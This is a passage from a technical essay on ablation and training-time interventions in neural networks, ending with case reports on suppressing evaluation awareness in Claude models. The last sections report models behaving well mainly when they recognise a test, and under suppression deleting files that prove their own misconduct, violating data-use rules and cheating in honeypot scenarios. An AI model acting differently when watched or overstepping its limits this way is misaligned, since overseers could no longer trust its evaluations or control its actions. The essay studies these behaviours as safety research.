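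Adam departs further from the conservation law. In the simplified version that Marcotte and colleagues analyse, every weight moves at the same speed, and the gradient determines only the sign of the change. In the one-weight model, this keeps |v| − |o| constant. If training starts from (v, o) = (1, 0.6), the difference is 0.4, and training to o·v = 2 ends near (1.63, 1.23). Ablation raises the difference to 1.63, so training still cannot reach the ablated weights. But for larger matrices, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity in their numerical tests.

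Lowering the learning rate doesn't restore the law either. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied the corresponding quantity in low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning. Over a short run with Adam, this quantity drifted by about the same amount however small the learning rate was.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, compared optimisers on a similar Shakespeare model. Morrow measured the corresponding quantity for the query and key matrices, which obey a law of the same form. The quantity stayed constant under SGD and shrank slowly under SGD with weight decay. Under AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, it was not conserved, and its trace moved away from zero in both directions. Weight decay can't explain this movement, because it only pulls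 the quantity towards zero.

Morrow also reset the quantity to zero every 200 steps by rewriting the query and key matrices without changing their product. The loss was about the same as in ordinary AdamW training. The quantity's value therefore seems to matter little to how well the model learns, and a network whose weights violate the law isn't necessarily broken. The law doesn't prove that ablated weights are unreachable for models trained with AdamW, but that isn't evidence that training would reach them.

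### Smaller networks inside larger ones

Training can come close to networks that lack a component. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that the loss landscape of a network with unconstrained weights contains the stationary points (where the gradient is zero) of narrower networks with the same architecture. For example, suppose we train a layer with eleven heads until the gradient vanishes, then add a twelfth head with V = O = 0. The gradient for V is proportional to O and the gradient for O is proportional to V, so both are zero. The query and key matrices also have zero gradient, because the head's attention has no effect on the output.

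An ablated head is different, because V keeps its trained value and O starts growing again as soon as training resumes. Here are three ways to remove the one-weight head, with the rate at which o would grow back if the target were again 2x:

| Weights (v, o) | v² − o² | Can gradient flow from (1, 0.6) reach them? | Growth rate of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.53, 0), the ablated weights | 2.35 | No | 3.06 |
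| (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | Yes, with a suitable target | 1.6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | No | 0 |

The last of these is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If v and o start very small, v² − o² is close to zero and training can stay near the saddle point for a long time.

With many components, such a start can produce a sequence of pauses. Suppose two heads handle separate parts of a task, with targets 2 and 1, and all their weights start at 0.001. While the weights are small, they grow like e^(2t) in the first head and e^t in the second. The first head's weights reach about 1 at t = 3.5, when the second head's weights are still only 0.03 and its contribution is 0.001. The second head's weights reach about 1 at about t = 6.9. Between those times, the network behaves almost as if it had only the first head.

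Ablating the second head in the finished network roughly restores the function the network computed at this plateau. Ablating the first leaves only the second head, a state that never occurred during this run. Even when training builds a network one head at a time, it passes through only a few of the possible ablated networks, and the order in which the heads are learned determines which ones.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general theory of this pattern, including in attention-based networks, where a simple solution is one that needs few heads. Zhang and colleagues find that the pattern leads to sparse weights only when it comes from the initial weights. When it comes from the data, it leads to low-rank weights, in which many units may be active but share a few directions. A plateau in the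 loss is therefore not enough to show that whole heads are missing.

It is unclear how much of this happens in large language models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but calls the full training of deeper networks an open problem. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis et al., 2026) proves results about the escape from the first saddle, but only suggests that others follow in sequence. The behaviour also depends on the optimiser. In simplified models of linear attention, heads grow one at a time under gradient flow while the others stay near zero, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that this does not happen with a simplified version of the optimiser Muon.

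### Noise that removes neurons

SGD can also eliminate a component that has already grown. If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function outputs 0 for an input of 0, they will stay at zero under SGD. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) examines when random variation between batches pulls nearby weights into this state.

For a single neuron trained by gradient descent with noisy labels, the weights are drawn to zero if

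σ′(0)·η·ζ²/2 > |Σ x_i y_i| / Σ x_i²

where σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero, η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the noise. The right-hand side measures the strength of the signal in the data. With σ′(0) = 1, η = 0.1 and the target y = 2x, collapse requires noise above 6.3. If the target is y = 0.05x, noise above 1 is enough. The zero state can attract the weights even if it is a saddle point or a local maximum of the loss.

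Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, a count that excludes both vanished neurons and duplicates. The clearest evidence is for duplicates, which appeared as large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues did not test attention heads.

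Duplicate neurons show how a smaller network can differ from an ablated one. Two identical neurons are equivalent to one neuron with doubled output weights, so training has in effect reached a narrower network. But ablating one of the two removes half of their combined contribution, which the narrower network would keep in full. The formula also implies that the neurons that vanish completely are mostly those with a weak signal. Stochastic collapse is therefore poor evidence that training could have done without an important component, such as a Name Mover.

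### Dropout

Training with dropout rarely produces a network with a whole head ablated. If dropout acted on each of a head's 64 channels separately with probability 0.1, all 64 would be off at once with probability 10⁻⁶⁴. Even at a dropout rate of one half, the chance would be about 1 in 18 billion billion. Many transformers instead apply dropout after O, to the sum of all the heads' outputs, where it can't switch off an individual head.

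Dropout on attention weights is a partial exception. If a head at some position puts nearly all its attention on one token, dropping that weight removes nearly all the head's output at that position, which happens a tenth of the time with a dropout rate of 0.1. In the indirect-object task, the Name Movers' output matters only at the last position, so attention dropout could partly imitate ablating them fairly often. At the same rate, the probability of removing a head's output at 20 positions at once would still be only 10⁻²⁰.

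Some training methods randomly drop whole heads or layers. If each of 144 heads is dropped independently with probability 0.1, a given head is missing a tenth of the time, usually along with about 14 others. The chance that it is the only one missing is about 1 in 35 million. With 12 layers and the same rate, a given layer is the only one missing about 3% of the time. Dropping heads this way therefore often trains the network without a given head, but almost never in the state that a single-head ablation creates, where only that head is missing.

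Dropping heads during training still doesn't take the weights to the ablated point. It removes a head's output for one step but doesn't change O. The loss still depends on V and O only through VᵀO, so VVᵀ − OOᵀ stays constant under gradient flow. The network can therefore run without a head thousands of times during training and learn to work without it, but gradient flow still can't reach the weights that would remove the head permanently.

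### What depends on reachability

A claim about how the trained network works doesn't require the ablated weights to be reachable. In the one-weight example, training ended at (1.53, 1.31), and ablation moved the weights to the unreachable point (1.53, 0). Suppose someone rescales the trained weights by hand to (0.8, 2.5). Their product is still 2, so the head has the same output on every input, and zeroing it does the same damage. Ablation then gives (0.8, 0), which gradient flow can reach from the original start. The head plays the same role in both networks, so that role doesn't depend on whether training could reach the ablated weights.

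To claim what training would have produced without the head, we need to know which networks training can reach, but that isn't enough. Gradient flow reaches (0.8, 0) when the target is zero, but leaves that point immediately when the target is 2x. Conservation laws also don't determine how the network's other components would have developed without the head.

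## Experiments that intervene during training

Researchers block a component during training to find out what the network would have learned without it. They may hold the component's output constant from the first step, penalise the behaviour it would otherwise develop, or remove the part of the training signal that rewards this behaviour. They then compare the result with a normally trained network, ideally both before and after ablating the same component in that network.

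The two results can differ widely. In the earlier network with two hidden units, ablating the first unit after training almost eliminated the output, but when that unit was blocked from the start of training, the second unit learned the whole task.

But blocking a component doesn't isolate its role in the normal network. In the two-unit example, the second unit's weights end at 1 without the first unit and at 0.02 with it, so the two networks differ in more than the missing unit. In a larger network, blocking one component changes the gradients for all the others, and so can change everything the network learns afterwards. The final difference between the blocked and normal networks includes all of these changes.

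### One induction head instead of eight

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. After "A 0 B 1 A", for example, it predicts "0". Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on sequences of this form. Images of handwritten characters took the place of A and B, and the labels were chosen at random for each sequence. The networks had two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. For a long time their accuracy was about 50%, the result of picking randomly between the two labels in the sequence. Then it rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

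All eight heads in that layer became induction heads to some degree, and removing any one of them from the trained network hardly changed its accuracy. Removing even the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Singh and colleagues then kept one head at a time and removed the other seven. With Head 3 alone, the network still reached about 98% accuracy. With each of the others, accuracy depended on how strong an induction head it had become.

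To test whether the network needed several heads to learn the task, they retrained it from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head switched on throughout, once for each of the eight heads. Every run reached near-perfect accuracy, so even a head that was weak in the original trained network could still have learned the whole task. The sudden improvement came later in these runs, so the extra heads did make learning faster.

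The blocked runs did not reliably predict the order in which heads emerged in normal training. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest to learn on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped Head 1 develop sooner.

### Supplying a part in working order

Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse of blocking, which they call clamping. From the start of training, they set chosen activations to the values that a perfect version of one part of the circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest. If learning is sudden because several parts have to develop together, supplying all but one should make it gradual.

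Their toy model multiplies three learned quantities. In the simplest version, these are single weights a, b and c that have to satisfy abc = 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient flow changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three weights start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times higher, and a approaches 1 with no plateau.

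For the transformer, they used the version with only Head 3 in the second layer. Its circuit starts with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and records it. Head 3 uses this record to find the matching image, then copies that image's label.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
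| First-layer attention and its output | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer's record, the matching and the copying have to develop together. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two. Experiments that changed the data support treating matching and copying as separate parts. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed the learning of copying but not of matching.

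Ablating the finished circuit wouldn't have revealed these differences, because by then it needs all three parts. However, the network can succeed at this task only by using the labels in the sequence, so the results may not carry over to language models, which have many ways to reduce their loss.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) blocked a behaviour wherever it appeared instead of blocking particular heads. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads learn to attend from a word to its syntactic neighbours, such as from a noun to its adjective. Earlier work had found that pruning these heads from a trained model did more damage than pruning others. Chen and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the model needs them for grammar. The heads might be left over from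 an early stage of training but so entangled with the rest of the network that suddenly removing them damages it.

They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the usual loss for filling in words, the sum runs over syntactically connected pairs of words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so random guessing scores 0.50. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks used to test the model after fine-tuning.

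| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalizing syntactic attention during training lowered the score on a grammar test from 0.74 to 0.67, where guessing scores 0.50. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, though they accept that the suppressed model eventually finds other ways to represent some of that grammar. "Necessary" is too strong for a drop of this size. The penalty also lowered the GLUE score, so it harmed more than grammar. Encouraging syntactic attention didn't improve the grammar score, and among normally trained models, those with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar.

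The suppressed model also learned something that the normal model learned later or less well. Its loss fell sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training, and for a while it performed better than the normal model. Chen and colleagues argue that it had learned an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally competes with. They suggest that the model was using all the words in the passage, with less regard for their distance from the missing one. Ablating a normally trained model would be unlikely to reveal a strategy that this competition had kept it from learning.

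The timing of the block also mattered. Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, syntactic attention never surged as it normally does, even after the penalty was removed. Removing the penalty while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models. A temporary block can therefore have permanent effects, and a single blocked run shows only one of many ways a network could train without the component.

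### Human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox adapted this penalty to study a question they had already tried to answer with ablation. A language model's surprisal at a word, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, helps predict how long people take to read it. The prediction improves early in training, then usually gets worse around when syntactic and induction heads appear. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), they asked whether these heads cause the decline.

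They first ablated heads one at a time, at five checkpoints in each of five models, and checked whether removing more specialised heads improved the fit to reading times more. With four sets of reading data and two measures of specialisation, this gave 200 correlations. None were significant after correction for the number of tests, although some looked convincing. In Pythia-70M, for example, the correlation between how strongly a head matched repeated text and how much its removal helped was 0.7 on one set of data. More than half of the correlations weren't significant even before correction, and the pattern in the GPT-2 models was generally the opposite of that in the Pythia models.

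Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with one penalty on syntactic attention and another on copying. The syntactic penalty tended to improve the final fit to reading times, regardless of its strength or the dataset. On one dataset, the fit kept improving with the stronger penalty, whereas it declined in the normal model. The copying penalty gave mixed results, and on one eye-tracking dataset it worsened the fit at both strengths.

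The syntactic result is clearer than any of the ablation results, but the experiments differ in more than timing. The penalty acts on every head at once, while each ablation removed a single head. If several heads contribute to the same behaviour, removing one may have little effect because the others are enough to produce it. Ablating all the syntactic heads together after training would show whether this explains the discrepancy. The penalised models also had only two layers, and some of them still declined.

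### Removing the reward for copying

Induction heads appear in large language models at about the time the loss drops sharply. Many researchers have suspected that they enable in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Ablations of trained models have given mixed results. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) call induction heads essential for pattern matching in in-context learning, while Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, matter more. Yin and Steinhardt also observed that some heads behave like induction heads early in training and later take on other roles in in-context learning. If these heads need to pass through that early stage, induction heads could be vital during training even where ablating them afterwards has little effect.

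Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. If a text mentions "Mary Smith" twice, for example, HAPAX still counts the loss on the second "Mary" but ignores it on the second "Smith", because copying what followed the first "Mary" would predict that token correctly. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and another normally.

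At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate, in relative terms, than the normal model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The smaller number of scored tokens doesn't explain this. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left unscored, and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

They then tested the models on 34 tasks that call for an answer not found in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. When a task has few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples anyway, so they repeated the tests with examples that left it out. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that a model could predict by copying a similar token, which excluded 52.5% of the training data.

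| | Normal | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy at repeating random tokens | – | 66% | 89% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The first two averages in the middle row are close, but the results differ greatly between tasks. On three tasks that involve classifying or answering questions about whole sentences, the normal model averaged 39.2% and the HAPAX model 9.4%. When the examples excluded the right answer, the normal model scored 4.7% and the HAPAX model 18.1%. The normal model had apparently been copying labels from the examples, which works only when the right label is among them.

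Part of HAPAX's lead in the last row therefore comes from the normal model being misled. Translation and grammar tasks give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer barely changed their scores. The HAPAX model scored 6.1% on translation against the normal model's 4.3%, and 39.9% on grammar against 30.3%. It also learned the 34 tasks at about the same stage of training as the normal model.

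This is good evidence against the view that in-context learning in general can develop only after induction heads suddenly form. It is consistent with the ablations that found those heads important, since a trained network may rely on one mechanism even if training could have produced another in its place. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and ablating them still harmed performance on these tasks.

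HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it, so a weak form of induction might still have helped other abilities develop. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads strongly matched repeated text at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten heads that matched repeated text most strongly in the HAPAX model lowered the score of the token they attended to instead of copying it.

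Some of the remaining matching may come from the initial weights. When Şahin and colleagues patched the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest matching score among the untrained model's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that matched most in the final HAPAX model also responded to this patch.

The stricter version suppressed copying further but also lowered accuracy on the 34 tasks. That could mean copying matters after all, or that the stricter rule discarded too much other useful training signal. The main comparison uses a single random seed, but two further runs with different seeds and hardware, and one comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

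### Heads that change roles during training

Heads often change roles during training, but blocking a head throughout assumes that it would have kept the same one. Early in Pythia-1B's training, two heads in layer 15 carry almost all the information needed to make a verb agree with its subject. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 matters more than either, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a similar turnover among induction heads in models of about this size. Of the heads in either the first or the final induction circuit, only about a third were in both. Ablating heads only at the end of training would miss early heads that had since become inactive, even if later ones had depended on them.

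A set of heads can change from harmful to helpful. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked how Pythia models performed the indirect-object task over training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name to the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing, although its general loss was still improving. They identified 21 heads that contributed to the error. On new prompts, replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.804, from −0.753.

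These heads were copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads supported the new name instead. Later in training, the same 21 heads became useful, and replacing their outputs made performance worse. Dahiya and Blondin report this reversal only for the released 160M model, not for a second model trained separately. They had chosen the heads because they did harm when the model performed worst, so one would expect some of that harm to fade later, but not necessarily that the heads would become useful.

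The effect of a broader intervention changed sign more consistently. Disrupting the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name raised the 160M model's logit difference by about 0.9 at its lowest point and lowered it by about 4.1 at the end of training. Larger Pythia models and OLMo-1B, a model from another family, showed the same change of sign. Ablating the network only at the end of training would correctly show that it uses this information, but not that the information had once led it to the wrong answer.

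Dahiya and Blondin also changed what one head had learned without altering the rest of the network. In the finished 160M model, one head suppresses the repeated name more than any other. At the low point, that head gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. When they copied the head's final weights into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. In three models, such transplants closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

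A transplant leaves no time for other components to adapt, so it isolates the head's contribution better than a blocked training run does. But it combines weights from two stages of training, and normal training may never produce that combination. It also can't explain why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that finding out would require changing the data or intervening during training.

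### Removing a component and training again

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare sudden and lasting damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies of zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent lesions lost their song only temporarily. They attribute the difference to the effect of sudden silencing on downstream circuits, which makes the region seem more essential to singing than it is. They compare this with self-repair in language models and conclude that the effect of any intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

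The parallel with self-repair is loose, because self-repair happens within one forward pass, while the birds had time to recover. Ablating a component and then training the network further is closer to a permanent lesion. The researcher has to keep the component switched off, since training may otherwise restore it. The one-weight head in the earlier example began to regrow as soon as training resumed. If the network recovers, the remaining components were able to take over the job, but they may not have been doing it before.

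Training after an ablation also differs from training without the component from the start, because the other weights developed while the component was present. In the two-unit network, both procedures end with the second unit producing the entire output. In BERT, however, the lasting effects of temporary suppression suggest that a network's training history can affect its final state.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Lo and colleagues in which models relearned a concept very quickly after pruning had removed it. The pruning may have missed part of the concept, or related features may have made it easy to relearn. Comparing the models' relearning speed with how fast a similar model learns the concept for the first time would help to separate these explanations.

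Researchers use a similar procedure to test feature attribution, which ranks parts of an input by their importance to a network's prediction. If accuracy falls when they blank out the top-ranked pixels of an image, the network may have relied on those pixels, or it may do worse because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Remove-and-retrain addresses the second possibility by blanking out the top-ranked pixels of every image in the dataset and training a new network on the modified images.

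However, the retrained network may use different information from the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. Blanking out the first pixel will ruin the original network's predictions, but a retrained network can do just as well by using the second. Remove-and-retrain would then suggest that the first pixel was unimportant. The data are just as informative without that pixel, but the original network relied on it.

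### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses ablation to influence what a model learns. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, for example, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. With CAFT, researchers find directions in activation space that seem to represent the unwanted behaviour and ablate them during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

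The choice of replacement value makes a large difference to ablations after training, but Casademunt, one of CAFT's developers, argues in an online discussion that any constant will serve CAFT's main purpose. Let P be the projection onto the unwanted directions and c the constant. The ablated activation is

h′ = h − Ph + c

The derivative of h′ with respect to h is I − P for any c. Later layers therefore can't use variation along the ablated directions, and no gradient passes back along those directions.

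Casademunt accepts that the constant can still matter, because it changes the model's output and therefore what the model has left to learn. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, the target is 3, and h₂ is replaced by a constant, so no gradient reaches it. If the constant is 0, training has to raise h₁ to 3. If it is 2, training has to raise h₁ only to 1.

Casademunt and colleagues tested two variants of CAFT on two models to separate the two effects. The first variant changed the activations but let gradients through. It worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model but didn't reduce the unwanted behaviour at all in the other. The second variant blocked the gradients without changing the activations, and it recovered most of CAFT's benefit in the model where the first had failed. They don't know why the models differ, but suggest that removing the directions pushed one model towards the unwanted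 behaviour and the other away from it. A push towards the behaviour during fine-tuning can help, because the weights then need to change less to produce it. So the importance of the constant may vary greatly between models.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, compared ablation during and after fine-tuning. The models had learned to write vulnerable code from examples that carried warnings against it. Setting four sparse-autoencoder features to zero after fine-tuning left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, while setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar infers that other pathways compensate when the features are ablated after fine-tuning. This was a small experiment by one author on models of at most 3 billion parameters. Holding the features at zero during fine-tuning also changes what the model has to learn, so the result doesn't prove that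 vulnerable code normally depends on them.

### Training a region for later removal

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Every component still takes part in the forward pass, but a mask m determines how much of the gradient passes back through an activation a:

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient, so a′ always equals a. The gradient passes back normally when m = 1 and is blocked when m = 0. The variant of CAFT that blocked only gradients also left the activation values unchanged.

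Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to prepare part of a network for removal. They added extra neurons to some layers of a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories, trying to confine what it learned from stories about trees and forests to those neurons. They reduced the original neurons' learning rate on selected tokens in the forest stories, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons would do most of the learning. They then deleted the extra neurons.

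Gradient routing depends on related knowledge collecting in the chosen region even when the researchers route only a little of the data there. In a separate experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the single token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. When they had labels for only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed the unwanted ability better than the other methods they tried, including training a new model after filtering out the labelled stories. Filtering fails here because the unlabelled stories still teach the model about forests.

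With complete labels, the filtered model shows what training would have produced without the forest stories, and Cloud and colleagues use it as the standard for the network to match after the region is deleted. Most ablation studies have no such standard. However, it shows the effect of leaving out data, not of leaving out a component. Even after this preparation, deleting the region damaged the model's performance on other stories, and Cloud and colleagues had to repair it with a few more training steps.

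## Case reports from large language models

Developers now use suppression to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They look for directions in activation space that seem to represent this recognition, push the activations away from them, and see whether the model behaves worse. The conclusion depends heavily on the controls, because nobody planted the mechanism, so there is no known answer to compare with, and training a second frontier model without the representation would be very expensive.

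### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the finished model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. For one set of scenarios, the synthetic honeypots, Anthropic measured activation only on the prompts, so the rise there couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

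Anthropic suppressed 14 vectors. Four were features that had risen in this way, and six were features found by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

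Anthropic replaced the activation h with h − αv at every token, where v is the vector and α the strength. It scaled all the feature vectors to the same multiple of the residual stream's average length. It chose the strengths ad hoc, aiming for the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

Subtracting a fixed amount from a feature's strength differs from ablating the feature. If a feature has strength 2 on one token and 0 on the next, subtracting 5 changes them to −3 and −5. A sparse autoencoder never assigns a feature a negative strength, so probably no input produces the resulting state.

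| Scenarios | Mentions a test (normal model) | Misaligned actions (normal model) | Misaligned actions under suppression | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

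Every vector made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most produced misconduct on 5% of prompts or fewer, and some produced none. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

### What the random directions rule out

Anthropic also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often, but took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that a push of that length in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause misconduct. If a single chosen vector were no different from the random ones, it would still have a 1 in 11 chance of having a larger effect than any of the ten, but several of the chosen vectors produced misconduct.

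The control matches the length of the feature vectors but not of the four vectors from prompt pairs, which Anthropic multiplied by a common coefficient without equalising their lengths. Some of those four may have had larger effects simply because they were longer.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb a network by very different amounts, since later layers may respond much more to some directions than to others. The random features reduced talk of tests less than the chosen ones did, possibly because they disturbed the model less overall. A stricter control would scale up each random vector until it changed the model's general output as much as the chosen vector did. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they compared removing the Name Movers with other removals that did comparable damage.

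Comparing the chosen vector with a random direction can't show what the vector represents, even if the two are perfectly matched. Anthropic considers it unlikely but possible that a vector mixes test awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting it would remove some of both. It thinks this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios very similar to the honeypots. This training could have linked signs of an artificial scenario directly to refusal, so that suppressing those signs weakens the refusal regardless of what the model would do in real use.

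### A situation that seems real, or a disrupted model

The misconduct may occur because suppression makes the model behave as it would if the situation were real, or because suppression puts the model into a state where it no longer weighs its actions properly.

In one scenario, the model can delete files that prove its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. It normally refuses to delete them, without mentioning a test. With a vector for "testing" suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the deletion. Anthropic notes that this silence is unusual in natural cases of misconduct, and suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning may have degraded.

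Longer conversations with an automated auditor give some evidence against general confusion. Anthropic had to steer the model less strongly in these conversations to keep it coherent. With the feature for fake content suppressed, the model trained a classifier on data it had been told not to use and wrote that it was violating the policy, so it still understood the rule. But suppression could have damaged whatever normally turns that understanding into a refusal.

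Anthropic also ran the early snapshot without intervention, ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. The four features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, even among responses that never mentioned a test. The model reached these states without ablation, so disruption can't explain the result. However, the correlation doesn't show that the features caused the difference in behavior.

Researchers could separate the explanations by rewriting each scenario so that it no longer looks like a test, then running both versions with and without suppression. The percentages below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

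| Scenario | Suppression | Misconduct if suppression makes the situation seem real | Misconduct if suppression only disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Obvious test | On | 8% | 8% |
| Realistic version | Off | 8% | 0% |
| Realistic version | On | 8% | 8% |

The existing experiments mostly cover the first two rows, where the predictions are the same. In the realistic version, there is no test awareness left to remove, so suppression should change the model's behavior only if it has some other effect. A mixed result would show how much each explanation contributes. Researchers should also check that the suppressed model still does ordinary tasks as well as before, since a small loss of reasoning ability might matter only in difficult scenarios.

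The financial-crimes scenarios come closest to the last two rows, because the model seldom said they were tests. Suppression caused no misconduct there, which counts against the idea that it disrupts the model in a way that causes misconduct everywhere. But the scenarios differ from the honeypots in many other ways, and the model may have recognised them as tests without saying so.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. Such models would provide another check, because the researchers already know what behaviour they learned for ordinary use. If suppression works as intended, the model should switch to that behaviour.

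The feature for fake content became more active on honeypots during post-training, and suppressing it increases misconduct. Anthropic infers that this increase in activity probably caused part of the improvement in the model's behaviour on these tests. But Anthropic suppressed the feature only in the finished model. To test the claim about training, it would have to block the feature during post-training.

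### Changing the input instead

Researchers can also change what a model reads, so that its activations arise from a real input. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one honeypot environment saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of one environment, and the line might work as a hint to behave well. But it shows that telling a recent model that it is being tested can change its behaviour without any unnatural activations.

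The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on a model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such passages from other transcripts reduced it. The changes were partial, perhaps because deleting the visible remarks did not remove all of the model's underlying recognition that it was being tested.

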